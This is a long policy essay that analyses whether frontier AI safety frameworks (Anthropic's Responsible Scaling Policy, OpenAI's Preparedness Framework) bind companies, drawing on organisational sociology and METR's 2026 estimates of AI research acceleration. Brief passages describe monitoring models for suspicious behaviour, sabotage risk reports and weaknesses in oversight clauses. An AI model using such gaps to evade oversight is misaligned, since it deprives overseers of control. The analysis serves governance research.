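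A fixed rule can work even when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, because the company can treat the threshold as reached whenever it can't rule that out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. This was practical because the third-level safeguards could be put in place without too much difficulty or expense. The higher levels would have been much harder to meet. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

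Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but they had moved slowly. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real, but add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should press for stronger regulation more actively than it seems to. Most developers probably consider themselves more careful than their rivals, so they can make the same argument, and nobody will pause if they all act on it.

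Williams and Freund also report a worry that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause. Precommitment was supposed to prevent motivated reasoning about whether to proceed, but here it may only have shifted that reasoning to whether the threshold had been reached. Removing those consequences removes the temptation, but it also makes the determination matter less, since a company can now find that a risk is high and go ahead.

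### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the rewrite even though he had made the best-known case for if-then commitments. He says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal, though many readers had taken the old policy as a promise to pause. He wanted the commitments to make companies build safeguards sooner and to give regulators tested practices to copy.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have become as good at blocking requests for help with biological and chemical weapons if its old policy hadn't required it in writing, because the work takes sustained effort from many teams that have other priorities. But people in the company generally understood the policy's fourth level to require protection against state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so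 heavily that the effect would be similar. He concludes that companies respond best to ambitious but achievable targets, and Anthropic now tries to choose goals of this kind for its Roadmap.

He also doubts that anyone can write good conditions for a pause in advance. He accepts that a company pausing on its own could sometimes be right, but thinks this depends on the political climate and on what evidence other people would find convincing. He expected that in the climate of early 2026, a company that stopped would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Hart's argument applies here to a single company, because Anthropic would be deciding whether to pause before it knew the facts that ought to settle the question.

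Karnofsky admits that a company flexible enough to do the right thing can also do nothing. The new policy requires Risk Reports and Roadmaps but does little to ensure that they are good, and for that he relies on employees who take the policy seriously. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence those employees have, or whether they will still have it next year.

### Four departures from the letter

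Anthropic had been asking for more flexibility since October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the exact requirements. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, but also concluded from them that it needed to track its own compliance better.

The departure that best supports the case against rigid rules concerns a safety margin. The policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to give warning before a larger model became dangerous. In one area of risk, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish this buffer. It explained that existing techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, so it had used observation and rough predictions instead.

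The late evaluations are weaker evidence. Anthropic said that the three extra days let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and most people would accept a short delay for better tests. But it then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, when a grace period of a week or two would have covered the delay.

Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing whether a model could work autonomously. It believed the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That may well be true, and a company shouldn't have to keep using poor tests just because it once wrote them down. But on one reading, the policy required Anthropic to amend the text before changing the tasks. Anthropic acted on the more convenient reading and clarified the wording afterwards.

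The tests left out some standard techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts, which weakens the case for relying on judgement. The three-month deadline may have contributed, since Anthropic said that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. But more freedom in choosing methods wouldn't have improved these tests, because the teams needed someone to check that they had used the standard ones.

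So the list gives one clear example of a rule that was impossible to follow, two of sensible changes that came with a generous reading or amendment, and one of incomplete work. Anthropic's second lesson, about tracking compliance, fits this record at least as well as its first. Anthropic could compile the list only because it had written down a date, a set of tasks and a number. If it had promised "adequate and timely testing" instead, it could have described the same year as full compliance.

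### Trust and published reasons

The main objection to guided judgement is that it is harder for outsiders to check. They could once test whether Anthropic had kept to its testing schedule by counting the days, but to check a "strong argument" they have to assess the argument itself, and may have to take much of the evidence on trust. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. For example, one of the Roadmap's first goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. Within six weeks Anthropic announced that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. An outsider can confirm the announcement but will find it harder to judge whether the original goal was ambitious.

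Defenders of the new policy reply that the old one bound Anthropic less than outsiders thought, because it already had an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments the company won't follow. They criticised the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably, largely because Risk Reports explain why Anthropic went ahead and also cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant additional risks. They knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way.

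Publishing its reasoning can also constrain a developer's later decisions. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in May 2025, staff considering changes to its filters often pointed out that they would have to explain those changes in the next update. This is the recollection of someone who worked on the report, but the effect he describes is believable and doesn't require a threshold.

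How much outsiders can check depends on what the company publishes. They can look for gaps in an argument, compare it with the previous report, and repeat some of the tests on a released model, but they can't examine a redacted passage or test a model that only employees can use. If they find a mistake, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether it changes anything.

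## The case that documents bind only when outsiders can enforce them

A company that writes, applies and amends its own safety framework, as Anthropic does, can decide whether outside criticism changes anything. Some critics think this control matters more than whether the framework contains exact rules or broad aims, because the company can rewrite a rule or interpret an aim to suit itself. On this view, a document binds a company only if outsiders can find out what the company did and make it change course.

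The view draws on older research about schools, auditors, employers and government offices. None of it concerns AI, but it describes several ways an organisation can have impressive written rules that make little difference to what it does.

### How procedures lose touch with the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt official departments, policies and programmes partly because courts, professions and the public expect them, and that having them makes it easier to attract money and trust. Sociologists had previously explained these structures mainly as ways of coordinating an organisation's work. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner, for example, may gain grants and prestige even if its students learn no more.

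The rules an organisation is expected to adopt often don't suit its work. If it enforced them strictly, it would either do the work worse or reveal how often its staff depart from them. Many organisations therefore keep the official structure, let staff sort out the real work informally, and avoid looking closely at results. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Their examples are schools that play down measures of achievement and hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. Boards and accrediting agencies usually go along with it and accept credentials at face value.

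An organisation can be decoupled without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan think such organisations depend on people assuming that their colleagues are acting in good faith. They expect decoupling where results are hard to judge. Protection against AI disasters is hard to judge because a year without a catastrophe might mean that the safeguards worked, or that no capable attacker tried to get past them.

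If the theory applies to AI companies, they should have similar documents but different practices. METR's survey found many common elements in the twelve frameworks, but it compared only documents, so it can't show whether the companies' practices differ. Anthropic's review of its first year is mixed evidence. Its teams ran the required tests but left out standard techniques, which looks like decoupling. Under the theory, though, a decoupled organisation would avoid inspecting itself, and Anthropic looked for the gap and published it.

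Outside inspection may not solve this problem, because inspectors may only examine the same paperwork. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997), his study of how auditing spread through British public life. An auditor can't check every payment that a large company makes, so she checks a sample and otherwise relies on the company's own controls, such as a rule that two managers must approve any large payment. Power called this the control of control. If both managers sign without reading, the auditor will still find two signatures on every form and may well be satisfied.

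Quality certificates for manufacturers work similarly. The inspector checks mainly whether the manufacturer has documented its procedures and follows them, so a company could in principle be certified while making a product that doesn't work. Power also noticed that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit, and that people tend to respond to a scandal by demanding more audits without asking what an audit can detect.

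Power's criticism applies to one of the main proposals for checking AI companies. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explores having an independent party assess whether a company follows its framework, which could increase compliance and reassure outsiders. If the framework requires a committee to judge that the safeguards are sufficient before a release, the reviewer could confirm that the committee met, read the test results and recorded its judgement. The reviewer could then truthfully report full compliance even if a patient amateur could get past the safeguards. To discover that, the reviewer would have to attack the safeguards or hire someone who can.

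### How companies shape the law and keep the evidence

Courts can defer to a company's procedures too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but left much of its meaning open. American employers introduced grievance procedures, formal evaluations and, later, policies against harassment. People inside companies, and eventually courts, came to see these measures as signs that an employer was obeying the law.

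*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of anti-discrimination procedures that an employer had not discriminated. For example, a worker might sue for discrimination after her manager passes her over for promotion, and the employer might produce a handbook that requires managers to judge everyone by the same criteria. The judge ought to ask whether this manager used those criteria, but a deferential judge takes the handbook as sufficient evidence that he did.

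*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers did much better when judges relied uncritically on such procedures. This is a correlation, and judges may be more willing to praise a procedure when the employer already has a strong case. But Edelman and colleagues also found that judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal question concerned something about the organisation that could not be observed directly. Both conditions are likely in a dispute over AI risk, where a member of the public would face one of the richest companies in the world over whether its model was too dangerous to release.

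Judges and regulators also depend on information that the company holds, and the bureaucrats Weber described guarded their information closely. Prussian officials generally published only statistics that couldn't harm their plans, and the Persian shah's treasury officials used a secret script. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought officials extended it far beyond such cases because it protected their power. He thought they fought parliament's attempts to gather its own evidence for the same reason. In the chapter that *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints, he remarks that a secret is safer in a company's books than in a public authority's files.

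AI companies have good and bad reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart because the redactions look the same. A detailed account of a biology test might help someone build a weapon, so the company is right to withhold it. The company might also prefer to withhold a passage that shows how poor the test was. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern about a model passes through internal review and "selective disclosure" before it appears in a public report.

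Secrecy can also weaken a company's own board. Weber compared a ruler facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them. A board that can formally stop a release isn't much better off than Frederick if everything it knows about the model comes from the executives who want to release it.

### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

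Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how far the framework binds OpenAI. They used affordance theory, which describes what an object makes possible for the people who use it. In the theory's terms, a car that beeps until the driver buckles up "requests" seat belt use, while a car that won't start until the driver buckles up "demands" it. An object can also encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest because people can't work around them.

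Coggins and colleagues applied these terms to the clauses about three decision-makers: OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In their coding, the framework allows the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendations. It also allows him to decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster". They coded the board's power to reverse a decision as a request for intervention.

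Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. The framework requests evaluation of some risks in three of these categories but requires no evaluation in any of them. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any particular measure to reduce risk and allows the chief executive to release highly dangerous models.

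The paper's conclusion about guarantees is correct, but its method made that conclusion almost certain. One reason the paper gives for saying that OpenAI's framework demands nothing is that the framework is materially only a PDF file. By that test, no voluntary document could demand anything, even if it banned every model that scored above 60 percent on a hacking test. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's wording is weaker than another company's.

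The coding of individual clauses is more informative. Under the "filibuster" clause, a chief executive could act without the safety group's advice and still comply with the framework. OpenAI could fix this weakness in the wording without a regulator's help.

Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities. They point out that OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because these levels had played no operational role, but this seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them. They also say, citing a May 2024 announcement, that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee that oversees his decisions. Altman had left that committee in September 2024, when OpenAI made the computer scientist Zico Kolter its chair.

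Affordance theory also takes account of people's circumstances. Coggins and colleagues give the example of a football, which leads to a match only if people find it, can play and want to. They left the framework's legal context for later research, but this reasoning suggests that the same wording could bind OpenAI more tightly if a regulator could punish the company for ignoring it.

### Taking the text out of the company's hands

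*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues that governments should set the standards and enforce them. It cites as a precedent bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a bad economy. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks designed their own scenarios. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied baseline, adverse and severely adverse scenarios. Banks could still use their own models to estimate losses, but they could no longer choose a mild recession to make the test easier.

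Under Ayobami's proposal, a regulator would similarly define levels of AI risk and illustrate each with tasks a model at that level could perform. One task at the third of four levels is fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A company whose model reached that level would have to reduce the real-world risk to medium before releasing the model. Companies would report their test methods and results in advance, accredited auditors would check them, and an independent body could impose fines or require a licence before release.

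Shared definitions would prevent two companies from treating equally dangerous models differently. Ayobami points out that Meta's framework calls for safeguards only when a model has every ability needed for an attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it has only some. Enforcement would also protect careful companies, because their less careful rivals would have to wait for safeguards too.

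The comparison with banks is weaker on measurement. The Federal Reserve can put an unemployment rate into a scenario, and every bank knows what it means. Ayobami concedes that AI regulators would still rely considerably on the companies' technical expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same difficulty in a proposed governance framework. The proposal attaches duties and liability to "severe risk" without defining it, and leaves CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to develop evaluation methods later with the companies it will measure. The institute compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition of the incidents companies had to report four years after Congress passed it.

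Edelman's research suggests that the companies' existing tests could become the official measure of safety, and that regulators could stop asking whether those tests detect danger. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, already complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A regulator that only held a company to its written promises couldn't make it promise enough. To do that, the regulator would need the power to reject a weak framework and enough expertise of its own to recognise one.

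### What a document can do before anyone enforces it

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can accept all of this and still argue that the documents mattered before any law backed them. The documents created roles, such as running OpenAI's tests or sitting on its advisory group, that give people an official reason to ask awkward questions about a release. The best example is Karnofsky's claim that a written requirement got many teams at Anthropic to work on blocking weapons requests, though the claim comes from an insider.

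Meyer and Rowan's theory gives these defenders some unexpected support. They argued that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's official aims also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that the resulting confidence is in no way fraudulent. An employee who joins a safety team because of an optimistic public document may do careful work that no inspector ever sees. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling makes organisations less effective overall.

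Published promises also give critics a specific commitment to cite. Ayobami criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits. The criticism had force because Google had promised to report this information publicly, and without that promise the release would not have broken any commitment.

Finally, the documents gave governments a template. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the developers' industry body, notes that government and industry recognised the importance of such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when only a handful of companies had published one. California and the European Union later built requirements around similar documents. Lawmakers would have found this much harder if they had needed to invent the safety framework themselves.

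Critics can read the same history as another case of what Edelman described, in which companies design a form of compliance that later gains legal acceptance. If lawmakers copied only the headings, such as thresholds, tests and safeguards, a regulator can still demand better content under each. But the early documents may have weakened the eventual law if lawmakers also copied the company's freedom to decide what counts as enough.

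The clearest evidence that only enforcement binds companies would be that they weaken commitments just before those commitments would delay a product, or improve their safeguards only once a regulator can punish them. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. Such a change is strong evidence if a company abandoned an expensive safeguard just before a launch, but hardly evidence at all if it replaced a poor test with a better one.

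The strongest evidence that frameworks bind without outside enforcement would be a company holding back a profitable model because its framework required it to, before any law did. Records from the time would have to show that the framework changed the decision, since companies also delay models that are unfinished or too expensive to run. Low-cost safeguards are weak evidence, because a company might have adopted them anyway to avoid embarrassment.

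One way to test whether a framework binds without outside enforcement would be to follow a single company through a change in its text while its leadership, competitors and legal duties stayed roughly the same. If the company dropped a requirement and its staff went on doing the work, the requirement probably wasn't what had made them do it. If the work soon stopped, the requirement had been influencing them even without an enforcer. Comparing companies with strict and loose frameworks would be less useful. It wouldn't show whether the frameworks caused any difference in behavior, because careful companies probably write stricter ones in the first place.

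## Can a threshold be written so that everyone applies it the same way?

People can hold a company to a threshold only if they and the company agree on whether it has been reached. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good case because it contains a number, and because in 2026 outside researchers compared it with the company's internal data. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems able to speed up AI research could make every other danger develop very quickly. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

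### Full substitution and dramatic acceleration

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those employees hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would meet the threshold, but models that cost $6 billion would not.

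So far this test has been easy to apply. Anthropic grades its AI research by how much of the work AI does. By August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. It had not reached full autonomy in any area. In November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The statement appears in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and test results.

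People can agree about this mainly because the models are still far from the threshold. The wording could cause more disagreement later, because a model that could do everything except choose which experiments are worth running would not be a full substitute, even if it made research several times faster.

Anthropic covers that possibility with an alternative test, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". All of these conditions must hold:

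- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
- The pace is also double the fastest progress that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such contributions.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
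- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Because the pace has to double both baselines, the higher one determines the threshold. Suppose Anthropic scores its models on an index, would have expected 10 points of improvement a year without AI's help, and once achieved 12 points a year over three generations. The threshold is then 24 points a year, not 20. Readers can't look up either baseline in the policy. The expected rate is hypothetical, and the fastest observed rate depends on when AI's contributions became "significant". Someone who thinks this happened early will leave the later generations out of the baseline, and if those generations improved faster, the threshold will be lower.

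The conditions also require different degrees of confidence. Automation only has to be a plausible cause, while further acceleration has to seem likely, and Anthropic doesn't specify what probability either word means. Two people who both see a 25 percent chance that automation caused much of a doubling could disagree about whether it is a plausible cause.

### What has to double

Anthropic defines "double the rate of progress" as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, the baseline is a year in which the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two such years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, which a company progressing at double the rate would make in one.

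Progress at r times the baseline rate brings a yearly gain of 9 to the power of r, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain. A reader who doubled the ninefold gain instead would set the line at 18-fold, which is much too low because it is only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

The February 2026 version of the policy was less clear about what had to double. Its threshold was the compression of two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

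The same example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive and this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year rather than three times. If computing power still only triples, the total gain is 3 × 9 = 27. That is 9 to the power of 1.5, so capabilities are improving at one and a half times the baseline rate. Doubling the baseline rate would require a gain of 81, or 9 squared. If computing power still only tripled, researchers would have to make algorithms 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

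Even this assumes that doubling productivity doubles algorithmic progress, which Anthropic warns is not necessarily true. One reason, given in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), is that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

On the productivity reading, Anthropic might have been over the line by spring. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported an eightfold increase in the code each engineer contributed per day in the second quarter of 2026, though it added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. By October, staff using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

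Claimed productivity gains are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on a straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would mean AI helps as much as giving every technical employee four working hours for each actual hour, including time in meetings. The author thought this very unlikely, but a threshold set at doubled productivity would have required only half that gain.

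Anthropic said the April clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy. That may be true of what its drafters intended, but for anyone who had read the sentence the other way, the clarification raised the threshold considerably.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems, and that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

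The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2, as Brinsa recounts.

METR read the private version and published its conclusions in November. It calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, so "less than a factor of 2" was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

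This comes close to the test of predictability in which informed people receive the same facts and each apply the text to them. The researchers had confidential data and a numerical threshold, but could offer only a tentative majority opinion.

On the same day METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used data up to October. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true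 figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Readers of that study also had to judge whether its results put Anthropic past the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared the study with Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic announced its own conclusion about the threshold in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the first version, on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had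 observed from current ones.

A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But a customer who read only the system card wouldn't have known that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

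The words "observe or expect" in the policy made this determination possible. Including expectations makes sense because researchers have already done the work behind a faster trend by the time it shows up in benchmark scores, so a company that waits for the scores may respond too late. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to foresee when the company will act, because they can examine past scores much more easily than forecasts. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

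More of the reasoning may become public. On November 5 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for the policy, promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood in relation to it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Why an estimate of 1.9 couldn't settle it

METR's interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. In Anthropic's example, the threshold corresponds to an 81-fold gain in a year. The low end of METR's interval corresponds to a 27-fold gain, the central estimate of 1.9 to about 65-fold, and the high end to about 470-fold. If one treats the interval as a rough spread of probabilities around 1.9, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40 percent, so nobody could honestly report from this whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

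Whether the threshold was met then depends on how the company treats uncertainty. If it goes by the best estimate, 1.9, the threshold of 2 was not met. If it has to be 95 percent sure that the threshold was met, the evidence falls even further short. If it treats the threshold as met until it is 95 percent sure that the true value is below 2, the threshold was met. Anthropic's policy has no rule for choosing among these approaches, so people can agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions.

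More testing of the same models might narrow the interval, but it would not settle other disagreements. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

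The estimate also depends on which models are included. Thezvi notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

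METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It measured recent progress against Anthropic's average pace before October 2025, while the policy requires a doubling of the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. In the invented example, a company that had averaged 10 points a year and now gained 19 would have accelerated by a factor of 1.9, but by only about 1.6 if measured against its best three generations, when it gained 12 points a year. METR warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the recent increase look larger than it was. But if AI was already giving significant help during the baseline period, the baseline was too high and the true acceleration was greater than 1.9.

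People could also disagree about how to count automation's role. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, so someone who counted only AI's share would put the acceleration at 1.7 rather than 1.9. The policy's wording favours counting the whole acceleration, since automation has to explain only a substantial part of the doubling, but a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could argue for the narrower reading.

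Anthropic could remove most of these disagreements by specifying an index, a list of models, the baseline dates and a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose it had written that the threshold is met when the best estimate of growth in the index over twelve months reaches twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Everyone with METR's data would have agreed in October that the threshold had not been met. But a few weeks later Anthropic concluded that it should count as met, because the company expected faster progress than its current models showed.

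An exact rule would also depend on the index continuing to measure progress accurately. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get nearly everything right. An index of such tests could show progress slowing while research was speeding up. The index also measures well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far gains on them carry over to the messier work of deciding what to research. The vaguer phrase "aggregate capabilities" lets Anthropic account for such problems, but outsiders have to guess how it will do so.

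Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet say very specifically in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. It also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. Exact numbers seem better suited to these thresholds. A rule that required fuller records of AI research once an index had risen 1.3 times as fast as before might sometimes be triggered unnecessarily, but that would do little harm.

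### What crossing the line obliged Anthropic to do

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The company's plan for this threshold includes ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically, and wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It promises to publish Risk Reports on this work, with outside review.

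These are substantial tasks, but it is hard to tell when several of them are finished. An outsider could check whether a Risk Report had appeared, but would find it much harder to confirm that the logs cover "all critical" activity. The policy's table also gives no deadline for completing the tasks after a crossing.

Alongside its own plan, Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do at this point. Developers should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even a team backed by a leading state, or an insider with the highest level of access, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should also argue that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

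Anthropic makes an exception for when it is ahead. If it has a "highly capable" model or will develop one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Predicting a pause therefore requires knowing about Anthropic's competitors as well as its own models.

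Anthropic's determination, which was based on expected progress, also makes it unclear whether some of the framework's duties have begun. Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the automated-research threshold, and some duties apply only to such models, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. But dramatic acceleration concerns the pace of progress across many models, and in November Anthropic declared the threshold met without concluding that Mythos 5.2 met it. One reader could infer that no highly capable model existed yet, so those duties had not begun. Another could argue that crossing the threshold must have consequences, since there would otherwise be little point in declaring it. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

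The most visible restrictions of that month came from outside the threshold's text. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the original start date, and points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. The decision to delay therefore came before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Someone who knew only the policy and the determination could not have predicted either measure.

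### When a company can't rule a threshold out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons.

The protections included classifiers (separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers) and tighter security for the model's weights. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding outline of its plans, which described access controls for vetted users, real-time filtering, later monitoring of conversations, and rapid responses to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Someone who had read the outline and knew that the biology tests were no longer reassuring could have foreseen much of what Anthropic did.

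Anthropic also faced doubt in February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make what it called an affirmative case, identifying the main risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the assessments it used were more subjective than it would like.

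Anthropic didn't rely on those assessments alone. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That report served much the same purpose as the one that crossing the threshold would have required, though Anthropic never declared that the model had crossed it.

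METR (2026) found the evidence itself weak when it reviewed the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence for this, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of the model. METR was judging the claim about risk, not whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but both depend on how much research the model could automate.

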